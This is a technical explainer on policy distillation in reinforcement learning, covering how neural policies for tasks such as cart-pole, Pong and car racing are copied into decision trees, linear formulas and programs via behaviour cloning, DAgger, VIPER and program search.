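# Distilling neural reinforcement learning policies into decision trees and programs

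## What does it mean to copy a trained agent into a tree or a program?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. In most current work a neural network makes the agent's decisions, and such networks have learned to play video games, drive simulated cars and control simulated robots. A trained network is a long list of numbers, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them why the agent acted as it did or what it will do next. In policy distillation, one response to this problem, researchers train a simpler model, such as a decision tree, a short program or a formula, to imitate the network's decisions, and then read, check or run the simpler model.

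### Cart-pole and the basic terms

The usual teaching example is cart-pole, in which an agent pushes a cart along a frictionless track to keep a pole hinged on top of it from falling. In the version that Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documents (Gymnasium is a software library of test tasks), the agent receives the state at every time step as four numbers: the cart's position *x* and velocity *v*, and the pole's angle *θ* and angular velocity *ω*. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. It earns a reward of 1 for every step, and the episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. An older version stops at 200 steps, which is why some papers give 200 as the perfect score and others 500.

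A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action from what it observes. The return is the total reward over an episode, so a perfect cart-pole policy has a return of 500. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by *γ*^*t*, where *γ* is a little below 1.

One more quantity matters for everything that follows. The Q-value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. The value *V*(*s*) is the same expectation when the agent follows its policy from the start. The two are linked by

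*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*) + Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *V*(*s′*),

where *R*(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*, and the sum runs over all possible next states. When the pole stands upright and still, the Q-values of the two pushes are nearly equal, because later pushes can undo a mistake. When the pole leans 11 degrees to the right and is still falling, a push to the right may save it and a push to the left ends the episode. The gap between the two Q-values is then the whole of the remaining reward, and the literature calls such a state critical.

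### One controller in three notations

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, used what they call a standard policy network, with two layers of 64 neurons. For cart-pole, this network has 4,610 adjustable numbers. To work out the action for just one state by hand, a reader would multiply the four inputs by 256 weights, add 64 offsets, pass the 64 sums through a curved function, repeat these steps with 4,096 more weights, and finally compare two totals. Every weight can affect every decision, so no part of the network deals only with a pole that falls to the right.

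Now take a controller simple enough to say aloud: push the cart towards the side to which the pole is falling. Whether the pole is falling depends on its angle and on its rotation together, so a natural measure is *θ* + *Kω*, with *K* a positive constant. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, call this sum "pole urgency" and supply it to a decision tree as an extra input. As a tree, the controller has three nodes: a root that tests whether *θ* + *Kω* is above zero, a leaf that holds "push right" and a leaf that holds "push left". As a program it is

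```
if theta + K * omega > 0:
    push right
else:
    push left
```

and as a formula it is force = *F* · sign(*θ* + *Kω*), where *F* is the size of the push. The three notations come apart only when the rule grows. Trees grow by adding branches, programs by adding memory and arithmetic, and formulas by adding terms.

Published cart-pole policies can be almost this small. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a network trained to keep the pole up while moving the cart to the right, and trees of various sizes extracted from it. A tree with one test and two leaves was enough for the full 200 points. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) gives a one-line cart-pole program that pushes left if the sum of the recent cart positions minus the pole's latest angular velocity is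 above zero, and right otherwise. A reader can see at once that the program does not use the pole's angle. Brevity reduced performance here, as the better of the paper's two search variants averaged 183.15 points on this task, against 197.53 for the network and a threshold of 195 for calling the task solved.

A linear policy is just as compact. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, write one out for a different task, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The policy computes one weighted sum of the inputs per action and takes the action with the largest sum. With only two actions, as in cart-pole, this reduces to a single inequality with five constants. The formula can also be nonlinear. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) gives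 such a rule for cart-pole, learned from a trained agent's recorded behaviour, that does not use the cart's velocity.

The root of the tree above tests a weighted sum, which is called an oblique split. Most decision trees are axis-aligned, meaning that each node compares a single input with a threshold, so they can only approximate a diagonal boundary between "left" and "right" with a staircase of tests. An axis-aligned tree can still be short. Vos and Verwer obtained near-perfect cart-pole play from a tree with four leaves, which they trained directly instead of copying it from a network. The tree chooses left if the pole leans left and turns left, and right if the pole leans right and turns right. The other two leaves cover the cases in which lean and rotation disagree, where the cart moves towards the side on which the pole stands.

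### Learning by imitation, and why the student drifts

In distillation, the trained network is called the teacher (or, in older papers, the oracle or expert), and the model that imitates it is called the student or surrogate. The simplest method is behaviour cloning. The researcher runs the teacher for many episodes, records each state and the action the teacher took in it, and then fits the student to predict the action from the state, without using the reward.

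Behaviour cloning makes the student's error small on average over the states the teacher visits, but the student's return depends on its error over the states it visits itself. Statisticians call this mismatch covariate shift. In cart-pole, for example, a good teacher keeps the pole nearly upright, so the recorded data include very few states in which the pole leans badly. Sooner or later the student makes a wrong push, and the pole leans further than it ever did under the teacher. The tree still returns an action, but from a leaf that was fitted to quite different states. A second error is therefore more likely than the first, and a third more likely still.

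If the student agrees with the teacher in 99 per cent of the teacher's states, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting through 500 steps without an error is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. Nearly every episode therefore contains a mistake, and after the first one the 99 per cent figure no longer applies, because it holds only for the teacher's states. Most single mistakes in cart-pole are harmless, but the calculation shows why high accuracy on recorded data is poor evidence that the student can do the task.

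Experiments bear this out. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, fitted an ordinary decision tree to state-action pairs from their best-performing cart-pole model. The tree averaged 66.3 points, while their network averaged 500. Another tree in the same study, trained differently, scored 499.5, so the problem was not the use of a tree. However, this comparison does not separate drift from other faults in the fit. Verma and colleagues came closer to isolating drift when they searched for programs that imitate a network in a simulated car race, with and without adding situations from the program's own driving to the training data. Twelve hours of search without those situations produced no program that could complete the race on either of two tracks, whereas the search that included them found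 programs that finished on both. Kohler and colleagues, who distilled roughly 40,000 small policies, also found behaviour cloning less effective than DAgger, a method that collects states from the student's own runs. They think the reason is probably drift.

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) is designed to address this problem. The student acts, and the teacher labels each state the student reached with the action the teacher would have taken there. The researcher then adds these pairs to the data and fits the student again. Al-Tamari and Kadour used a simpler method, adding random noise to the teacher's actions while recording so that the data would include the teacher's recoveries from near-falls. Their tree then balanced the pole for 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. However, the paper is a student seminar project, and it reports a pole swing of about 0.5 radians, well beyond its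 stated failure limit of 0.209, so its further claims about stability deserve little weight.

### Replacing the network or explaining it

People build surrogates for two reasons. One is to replace the network, so that the tree or program runs in the machine and the network is needed only during training. The other is to explain a network that stays in use. The literature often does not separate the two. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Puiutta and Veith (2020), distinguishes intrinsic methods, where the model is interpretable by construction, from post-hoc methods, where a second, simpler model explains the original. It lists the programs of Verma and colleagues as intrinsic, although a search finds those programs by imitating a network, and lists distilled trees from other work as post-hoc. Both labels are defensible because the right label depends on which model ends up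 acting. Verma and colleagues explicitly describe "replacing" the network with readable source code.

The two purposes need different evidence. Once training is done, a replacement doesn't need to agree with its teacher. It needs to perform well by itself, under the conditions in which people will use it, and to have the particular properties they want. Return alone cannot establish those properties. The cart-pole tree of Bastani and colleagues earned a perfect 200 points, but neither it nor its teacher was stable in the engineer's sense of bringing the pole back to rest upright, because the reward only requires that the pole does not fall.

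A surrogate meant to explain a network must choose the same action as the network in each state the network encounters. Drift matters less here because the surrogate never acts, so its errors don't affect which states come next. Equal return is weak evidence that the actions match. Bastani and colleagues also distilled a network that played a simplified version of Pong, and both the network and the tree achieved the maximum score of 250. A formal check then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree moved the paddle back and forth and could miss the ball. The network did not have this flaw. An engineer who had read the tree to learn about the network would have wrongly reported the flaw, and might as easily have missed a real flaw in the network.

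On four tracks not used in training, the neural network crashed every time, while the racing program finished every race. The program also steered far more smoothly. This makes it a good replacement for the network, but it doesn't explain the network's behavior on those tracks, because it behaves differently there.

### What the surrogate takes as input

The cart-pole tree is readable partly because its inputs are. A person can make sense of a test such as "is the pole's angle above 0.05?" but not "is pixel 4,117 brighter than 0.3?", and Vos and Verwer picked their test tasks for this reason. Most surrogates in the literature take named quantities as inputs. When the agent works from images, someone must first supply an object extractor, software that turns each frame into a list of positions and speeds.

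Bastani and colleagues did this for the full Atari version of Pong. Their teacher network took in screen images, while their tree used the ball's position and velocity and the motion of the player's paddle. Silva and colleagues replaced the screen of the strategy game *StarCraft II* with a list of 37 numbers about friendly and visible enemy units. Kohler and colleagues used existing object-based versions of Atari games, with inputs ranging from 20 numbers for Pong to 452 for *Breakout*. Verma and colleagues kept to tasks with symbolic inputs and left perception for later work.

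If the copy is meant to replace the network, this takes extra engineering work, and the extractor becomes one more component that can fail. Bastani and colleagues consider the restriction reasonable in safety-critical systems, since most proofs about a controller need a model of the world in terms of such quantities anyway. The problem is more serious if the copy is meant to explain the network, because whoever writes the list decides in advance what the explanation can mention. If the network reacts to something on the screen that isn't on the list, the tree can't show it and will attribute the resulting actions to whichever listed quantity happens to vary with it.

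### Simulatability

Researchers have no agreed measure of how readable a policy is. They most often rely on simulatability, which is how easily a person can work through the policy by hand to get its action. Kohler and colleagues follow the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton in distinguishing two senses of the word. One is how easily a person can compute the action for a single state, and the other is how easily they can read through the entire policy.

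A questionnaire in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) covers both senses. It asked people which action a cart-pole tree gives for one particular state, which tests the first sense. It then asked whether the tree ignores the cart's position, as in theory it should, and whether it treats left and right symmetrically. Answering either of these questions requires looking at more than one path through the tree. Silva and colleagues tested only the first sense. Fifteen participants traced cart-pole policies for five states each, and they were faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a network, even though the researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic manageable. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up.

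As a tree grows, each decision can remain easy to follow while the policy as a whole becomes hard to understand. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees of depth 15 with about 1,800 internal nodes for each agent. A person needs at most 15 comparisons to get one action from such a tree, but must take in about 1,800 tests and as many leaves to know what it does in general. By comparison, a cart-pole network with two hidden layers of four neurons each has 50 parameters. This is why Lipton holds that a compact network can be more interpretable than a deep tree, and why a paper with "tree" in its title may not offer a readable policy. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) starts with trees distilled from networks and prunes them step by step, so that a reader can follow how the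 large tree became a small one.

### Where the idea came from

Distillation combines two older lines of research, model compression and imitation learning. In model compression, a large, accurate model labels data, and a smaller model learns from the labels. Bastani and colleagues trace this approach to a 2006 paper by Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil. Among imitation learning methods, Kohler and colleagues credit behaviour cloning to Dean Pomerleau's 1988 work on a self-driving land vehicle, and DAgger to Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell.

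Research on model compression gave a reason to expect this copying to work. Bastani and colleagues adopt its view that large networks do better than simpler models because they are easier to train, not because simpler models can't represent the same behaviour. If that is right, a small tree that plays well may exist even where direct training fails to find it, and a trained network can guide the search. Their own comparison fits this view, since an earlier method that trained a tree policy from experience, without a teacher, reached only 104.3 of 200 points on cart-pole after 200,000 training episodes.

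Two 2018 papers shaped later work. Both train a neural network first, then have a structured policy imitate it, using data from the structured policy's own runs. Bastani and colleagues wanted policies whose properties they could prove. Their algorithm, VIPER, produces decision trees and concentrates on the critical states. Verma and colleagues wanted policies that people could read as source code, and they search the programs that a designer's grammar allows.

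## How does VIPER turn a neural policy into a decision tree?

VIPER builds on two older algorithms: CART, which grows a tree from labelled examples, and DAgger, which determines which examples to collect. VIPER adds a rule for how often each example should appear in the tree's training data, based on how much a wrong action in that state could reduce future reward.

### Growing a tree with CART

CART (classification and regression trees) comes from a 1984 book by Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone. In distillation, the examples are states, each labelled with the teacher's action. CART starts with all the examples in one group at the root. It tries every input and every threshold that would divide the group in two, and scores each split by how mixed the labels are in the resulting groups. The usual score is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ *p*(*a*)², where *p*(*a*) is the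 share of a group's examples labelled with action *a*. A group with only one action scores 0, and an even mixture of two actions scores 0.5.

Suppose a cart-pole dataset holds 60 states labelled "left" and 40 labelled "right". Its impurity is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. A test on the pole's angle might split the states into one group with 50 "left" and 5 "right" and another with 10 "left" and 35 "right". These groups have impurities of about 0.17 and 0.35, or 0.25 on average when weighted by size. CART keeps the test with the lowest average and repeats the search inside each group until the groups are pure or the tree reaches a depth limit. Each leaf outputs the most common action among its examples. If the labels are numbers, such as a force, CART minimises the squared error instead, and each leaf outputs the average of its labels.

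CART searches greedily, choosing each test for its immediate gain and never revising it. This makes the search fast, but it can miss two tests that are useful only in combination, so it may not find the best tree of a given size. CART also weights every example equally unless someone changes the data.

### Collecting states with DAgger

DAgger starts with data from the teacher's own episodes. It then repeatedly adds states that the student reaches, labels them with the teacher's actions, and refits the student to all the data so far. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also allows the teacher to take some of the actions while the student is collecting data, because poor early students may reach states that no competent policy would. The paper reports that the simpler version without this mixing often works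 best in practice, and VIPER uses that version.

Ross and colleagues also give bounds on how much worse than the teacher a student can do. Take a task of *T* steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and let *J* be a policy's expected total cost. If a student trained by behaviour cloning disagrees with the teacher in a share *ε* of the teacher's states, then

*J*(student) ≤ *J*(teacher) + *T*²*ε*.

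The square appears because the student has *T* chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. For DAgger, after enough rounds, the best student satisfies

*J*(student) ≤ *J*(teacher) + *uTε*_N + O(1).

Here *ε*_N is the lowest error that any policy of the allowed form achieves on the states collected over all *N* rounds, and O(1) is a term that does not grow with *T*. *u* is the most that one wrong action can reduce the total reward if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards.

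With 500 steps and an error of 1 per cent, the behaviour-cloning bound allows an extra cost of 2,500. This is uninformative, because no policy in this task can cost more than 500. If the teacher can repair any single mistake at a cost of 2, the main term in DAgger's bound is 10. But in a task with critical states, such as cart-pole, *u* can be as large as *T*, and DAgger's bound is then no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

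### VIPER line by line

A teacher trained by reinforcement learning often comes with Q-values, which show how much each wrong action would reduce the expected return. Plain DAgger doesn't use these values, but Bastani and colleagues add one step that does, shown in the sixth line of the procedure below.

```
D = empty dataset
policy[0] = teacher
for i = 1 to N:
    run policy[i-1] for M episodes, recording the teacher's action in each state
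    add these state-action pairs to D
    D' = sample from D, with probability proportional to V(s) - min Q(s, a)
    policy[i] = tree that CART grows from D'
return the best of policy[1], ..., policy[N]
```

The first five lines are plain DAgger, with the teacher acting in the first round and the newest tree in every later one.

The resampling step weights each state *s* by *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*). *V*(*s*) is the teacher's expected return from *s*, and min *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return if the agent takes the worst available action once and then follows the teacher. The difference is the most that a single wrong action can reduce the expected return in that state. It is large in critical states and close to zero where all actions do about equally well. VIPER then draws a new dataset *D′* in which heavily weighted states appear many times and lightly weighted ones appear rarely.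 Bastani and colleagues can use CART unchanged because a state that appears 80 times in *D′* counts 80 times in the impurity.

CART then grows a new tree from *D′*. A later tree may be worse than an earlier one, because each comes from a fresh sample and a greedy search. In the last line, VIPER therefore compares all *N* trees on validation data and returns the best.

Three states with two actions each show what the weights do, assuming that each state occurs once in *D*.

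| State | Q-value of the teacher's action | Q-value of the other action | Weight | Share of resampled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| B | 10 | 2 | 8 | 93% |
| C | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 6% |

Suppose the tree is too small to get all three states right and must be wrong either in B alone or in both A and C. Plain DAgger selects the tree that is wrong in B, because it agrees with the teacher in two states out of three. But the mistake in B reduces the return by 8, while the mistakes in A and C together reduce it by 0.6. In the resampled data, the tree that fails in B is wrong 93 per cent of the time and the other tree only 7 per cent, so VIPER selects the tree that is wrong in A and C.

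The weight measures how much the worst action in a state would lose. If a state has three actions worth 10, 9.9 and 0, its weight is 10, even if the tree's only mistake is that it sometimes picks the second-best action and loses 0.1. VIPER then uses branches to separate two actions of nearly equal value.

### When the teacher has no Q-function

Many training methods adjust action probabilities directly and never learn Q-values. For such teachers, Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each action. They justify this with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where a good policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)). Under that assumption, log-probabilities and Q-values differ only by a constant in each state, and the constant cancels when VIPER subtracts the lowest value from the highest.

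If a network gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 each, the weight is 0. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is about 2.2, and at 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 4.6. The weight directly measures how strongly the network favors one action over the other. A network trained in some other way may strongly favor one action in a state where the choice doesn't matter, and VIPER would then concentrate on the wrong states.

### The guarantee and why trees fall outside it

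Bastani and colleagues prove their bound for Q-DAgger, a version of the algorithm that puts the weight directly into the loss that the student minimises:

*J*(student) ≤ *J*(teacher) + *Tε*_N + Õ(1),

where Õ(1) also hides logarithmic factors. The factor *u* has disappeared from the front, but the cost of mistakes is still there, inside *ε*_N, which now counts each error by the weight of its state. This is an improvement because *u* depends on the single worst state, whether or not the student makes a mistake in it. A Q-DAgger student that errs only in harmless states has a small *ε*_N and therefore a good bound. The paper also constructs a task in which unweighted agreement picks the worse of two policies and the weighted loss picks the better one.

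The number of rounds the bound requires grows with the square of *T* and the square of the largest weight. In practice, researchers run far fewer rounds, and the Pong experiment below used 80.

The bound does not apply to trees. Its proof needs a learner whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Such learners exist for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so moving downhill always leads towards the minimum. A tree's loss is not convex, because it stays the same as a threshold moves and then jumps when the threshold passes an example. Changing the test at the root also changes which examples reach every node below it. CART does not search all possible trees, so even within one round it may return a tree much worse than the best one. VIPER is therefore a heuristic modelled on an algorithm with a guarantee, and the evidence for it is experimental.

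### The Pong experiment

The main experiment compares VIPER with plain DAgger on Atari Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The teacher, a deep Q-network trained to estimate Q-values from screen images, won every point. Bastani and colleagues grew trees with depth limits from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score.

VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while plain DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459, and for a score of 0, they needed 31 and 127. The DAgger runs used the same kind of data collection without the weights, so the gap is good evidence that the weights matter. However, this evidence comes from only one game, in which critical and harmless moments differ markedly. For example, most movements can still be undone while the ball travels away from the paddle.

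VIPER needed a tree six times as large to raise its score from 20 to 21. A 769-node tree has 384 tests and 385 leaves, which is small enough for a computer to check quickly but too large for a person to read through. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees they could verify, and later researchers who wanted readable ones have had to change the method.

### Leaves that hold formulas

Constant leaves are wasteful when an action is a number, such as a motor's torque, because the tree can only approximate a smooth controller in steps. Bastani and colleagues' tree for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes. A linear-model tree instead puts a small linear formula in each leaf, which computes the action from the state. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) cites Linear Model U-Trees, which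 Guiliang Liu and colleagues used to explain policies for simple control problems, and a later version that adds pruning.

Bastani and colleagues also used linear leaves for a cart-pole whose controller can choose any force up to a limit. The teacher was a classical controller computed from the equations of motion rather than a neural network. A tree with one axis-aligned test and two linear leaves scored the full 200 points.

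*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) combines linear leaves with oblique tests. It runs the teacher, clusters the visited states, samples new states around the cluster centres with a little random noise, and labels each new state with the teacher's action. The clustering keeps the many near-identical states at the start of each episode from dominating the fit.

To find a split, ORCAID draws many random dividing planes through the data. For each plane, it fits a linear formula to the teacher's actions on each side, and it keeps the plane with the lowest squared error. If that error is still too high, an evolutionary search adjusts the plane. After growing the tree, ORCAID removes terms that barely affect the error and merges neighbouring leaves when one formula fits them almost as well. It repeats the process in a DAgger loop, adding only states where the copy's action is far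 from the teacher's.

For mountain car, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, only two rules remained after merging. One sets the force to 0.8*x* + 0.4 and the other to 0.6*x* − 0.5*v* − 0.9, where *x* and *v* are the car's position and velocity, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The car did as well with these rules as with the network.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine control tasks against CART trees trained in a DAgger loop and two rule-learning methods, RuleFit and Cubist. ORCAID generally matched or beat the returns of CART and RuleFit, usually with much smaller models than CART's. Cubist came closest to ORCAID and scored slightly higher on half-cheetah, but the difference was not significant and Cubist's models were always larger. On half-cheetah, the hardest task, ORCAID took about 30 minutes, while CART took 15 seconds.

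The CART trees had no Q-value weights, so this is not quite a comparison with VIPER. The paper describes VIPER as limited to policies based on Q-values, which overlooks the log-probability substitute. A better reason to leave out the weights is that a continuous action has no short list of alternatives from which to pick the worst. ORCAID's rule for adding data uses only the distance between the two actions, so it treats a harmless difference the same as a disastrous one of equal size. The evidence on readability is also weak, because six language models rated the rules and no people did.

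Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also mirrored the region where a rule applies, for instance by reversing the sign of a joint angle, and used the rule instead of the network in the mirrored region. This raised the return in several tasks, sometimes with a tree that had only one test. On a simulated swimmer, whose body is symmetric, they take such a gain as a sign that the network had not fully learned the symmetry.

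### Trees for a team of agents

With several agents, how much harm one agent's mistake does depends on what the others do. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) first tries the direct extension of VIPER, called IVIPER, which runs VIPER for one agent at a time while the neural teachers control all the others. Each tree therefore learns to work alongside expert teammates, even though it will be used alongside other small trees.

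MAVIPER changes this in three ways. All the trees act together during data collection. MAVIPER computes the weight of a state by averaging over the actions the other agents might take, instead of assuming that they act as the teachers would. The trees also grow together, one level at a time. Before each split, MAVIPER predicts which agents' finished trees will choose the right action in each training example, and it drops the examples in which too few of them will. The reasoning is that one agent's correct action achieves little if its teammates choose the wrong ones.

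Milani and colleagues tested MAVIPER and IVIPER on three simple simulated tasks, with trees no deeper than six levels. The two methods often did about equally well when a single tree replaced one member of a team of networks. When trees controlled the whole team, MAVIPER was significantly better at every depth in a task where three agents must cover three targets without colliding, but was ahead in only two of the settings in a predator-and-prey task.

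The clearest case was a task in which two defenders must cover two targets while an adversary tries to identify the real one. Against a range of adversaries, the success rate of MAVIPER's defenders was 0.44 higher than that of IVIPER's. Judging by their trees, this may be because MAVIPER's defenders mostly based their decisions on different targets, while both of IVIPER's attended mainly to the real one, which left the other uncovered and could reveal which was real. For the adversary in the same task, neither method did better than a tree fitted to recorded expert episodes without any weights, apparently because the adversary's job was simple enough for plain imitation.

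### Other ways to decide which states matter

VIPER uses Q-values to choose the tree's training examples, while Deproost and colleagues use them to decide where their copy of the neural policy needs more detail. Their copy is a set of reference points, each with its own linear formula, and has no tests like those in a decision tree. It computes the action with the formula of the nearest point. This divides the space into regions, one around each point, which form a Voronoi diagram.

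The procedure starts with one point and fits its formula to the teacher's recorded actions. It then uses the teacher's critic, the network that estimates Q-values, to evaluate the actions the copy would take. Among states far enough from the existing point, it selects those with the lowest values, groups them into clusters, and places new points at the cluster centres. It then refits the formulas and repeats. The table gives averages over 20 runs and includes a version that places new points at random for comparison.

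| Task | Teacher's return | Return, critic-guided | Return, random | Regions, critic-guided | Regions, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Mountain car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

With the critic, the copy needed many fewer regions and had slightly lower return on mountain car and lunar lander. On the walker, both versions fell far short of the teacher. Deproost and colleagues trained only on the teacher's own episodes, with no DAgger loop, so drift may explain part of that gap. The selection rule is also flawed because it ranks states by the value of the copy's action, not by how much that action loses. State C in the earlier example has a value of at most 5, so it would rank as the most urgent of the three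 even if the copy already acted correctly in all of them.

SILVER selects examples in almost the opposite way to VIPER, choosing states in which the network is close to switching from one action to another. The Q-values there are often nearly equal, as in state A, to which VIPER gives almost no weight. SILVER's approach is useful for mapping the boundaries between the network's actions, but the tree may then be trained on few of the states in which a mistake has serious consequences.

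The original 2025 version of SILVER handled tasks with two actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extended it to two Atari games, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Road Runner*. A neural network first reduces the screen images to 16 numbers. For each state, the method computes the Shapley value of each number, which is its average effect on the policy's output over all combinations of the other numbers. It then groups the states by their Shapley values into as many clusters as there are actions. For every pair of clusters, it finds a state about equally far from both centres and labels it with the action the trained network would take there. Finally, it fits a tree to these labelled states.

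*Ms. Pac-Man* has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of actions, so the tree learns from just 36 labelled states. Qian and Zhao nevertheless report that one of three trees scored slightly higher than the network it was copied from, while the other two scored slightly lower. In *Road Runner*, with 153 labelled states, two of the three trees scored slightly higher than their networks. Closer agreement with a network's actions did not always mean a higher score. The trees are also less readable than they look, because a typical test checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173, and nobody knows what feature 12 stands for. The tree replaces only the last part of the original policy, since the network that computes the features from the screen still has to run.

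## How does a search find a program that imitates a network?

CART can grow a tree greedily because each new test improves the fit a little by itself. Programs cannot be built this way because an unfinished program usually cannot run, and changing one operator in a finished program can change every action it takes. Researchers therefore generate many candidate programs, compare their actions with the network's, and keep the closest match. The number of candidates grows so quickly with program length that this works only if researchers first restrict the form a program can take.

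### Policy languages and sketches

Verma and colleagues wrote their policies in a small language designed for the purpose. A program in this language receives the current reading and recent history of every sensor. The expression `peek(h, -1)` returns the latest reading of sensor *h*, `peek(h, -2)` returns the one before it, and `fold(+, h)` adds up the last few readings. The rest of the language consists of constants, arithmetic, comparisons and if-then-else. The agent runs the whole program at every time step to get its next action.

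Even this language permits far too many programs, so the designer also supplies a sketch, a grammar that narrows the choice for one task. For car racing, the sketch was built around PID control, a standard technique for holding a measured quantity near a target, as a car's cruise control does with speed. At each step the controller computes the error *e*, which is the target minus the current reading, and sets

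action = *c*₁ · (current error) + *c*₂ · (sum of recent errors) + *c*₃ · (change in error since the last reading).

PID stands for the controller's three terms: proportional, integral and derivative. The proportional term pushes harder the further the reading is from the target. The integral term corrects a small error that persists, and the derivative term reduces the push when the error is already shrinking quickly, which prevents overshoot.

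The racing sketch allows a program to be a single PID controller or an if-then-else that switches between several. A condition compares a weighted sum of sensor readings with zero, and conditions can be joined with "and" or "or". The designer fixes this form in advance, and the search has to find which sensors matter, when to switch, and the constants. If the best way to drive doesn't fit this form, the search cannot find it. More recently, *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) has a language-model agent propose the structure and a conventional search fill in the gaps.

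### Neurally directed program search

The obvious way to search would be to run each candidate on the track and keep the one with the highest return. However, return depends on thousands of successive decisions, and a slightly different constant can put the car into a wall at the first bend. The return therefore jumps irregularly from one program to the next. The distance between a program's actions and a good network's actions is an easier target, because each situation contributes to it separately. Verma and colleagues define this distance as

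*d* = Σ ‖program(*h*) − teacher(*h*)‖,

where the sum runs over a set of recorded sensor histories *h*. Their algorithm, neurally directed program search (NDPS), works as follows.

1. Let the teacher drive a lap, and record the sensor histories and its actions.
2. Generate a pool of programs that imitate these actions closely, run each one in the simulator, and start from the one with the highest return.
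3. Let the current program drive a lap, ask the teacher what it would have done at each point, and add the answers to the data.
4. List program templates, which resemble the current program but have blanks in place of constants.
5. Fit the constants of each template, and keep the program with the smallest distance from the teacher.
6. Measure the return of the new program. If it has improved, go back to step 3. If not, stop and output the previous program.

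The third step applies DAgger's idea to programs. To make templates, the algorithm blanks out the constants in the current program, deletes some of its parts and generates replacements using the sketch's rules, trying shorter versions first. It then chooses the constants by Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of how the distance depends on them and uses it to pick which values to try next. For tasks with only two or three possible actions, Verma and colleagues also tried a constraint solver, which did better. On mountain car, the solver's program averaged −108, just above the threshold of −110 for solving the task, while the program from Bayesian optimization averaged −144.

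Reward enters this procedure only when the algorithm picks a starting program and when it decides whether to stop. Everything in between is imitation.

### The program that drives the car

The main test used TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, with 29 sensors as input and steering and acceleration as output. The published acceleration program, found on the Aalborg track, uses only two of the sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. It sets the accelerator to 3.97 times the current error, plus 0.01 times the sum of recent errors, minus 48.79 times the latest rise in engine speed.

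Suppose the car is off the centre line and its engine speed has held steady at 0.30. The error is 0.10, so the first term gives about 0.40, the second adds almost nothing, and the car accelerates moderately. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.29 to 0.30, the last term subtracts about 0.49, and the total falls slightly below zero. The program therefore accelerates a little at a time and stops whenever the engine speed rises this quickly.

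Reading the program also suggests that its one condition has little effect. The paper's proofs about this program assume the car's position is between −1 and 1, so the band around the centre line is extremely narrow, and the car probably spends most of each lap aiming for 0.40. The steering program is a single PID controller with no condition, and it aims for the centre of the track.

On CG-Speedway-1, the easier training track, the network averaged 54.27 seconds a lap and the program 61.56 seconds. On Aalborg, which is harder, the network took 109.66 seconds and the program 158.87 seconds, or 45 per cent longer. Programs without if-then-else were 0.04 seconds slower than the full version on CG-Speedway-1 and about six seconds slower on Aalborg.

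The teacher and the sketch mattered far more. Without the teacher, the search found a program that took 2:07.09 on the easier track, but none that could finish on Aalborg. Without the sketch, it found no program that could complete either race. The same happened when it lacked the histories from the program's own driving.

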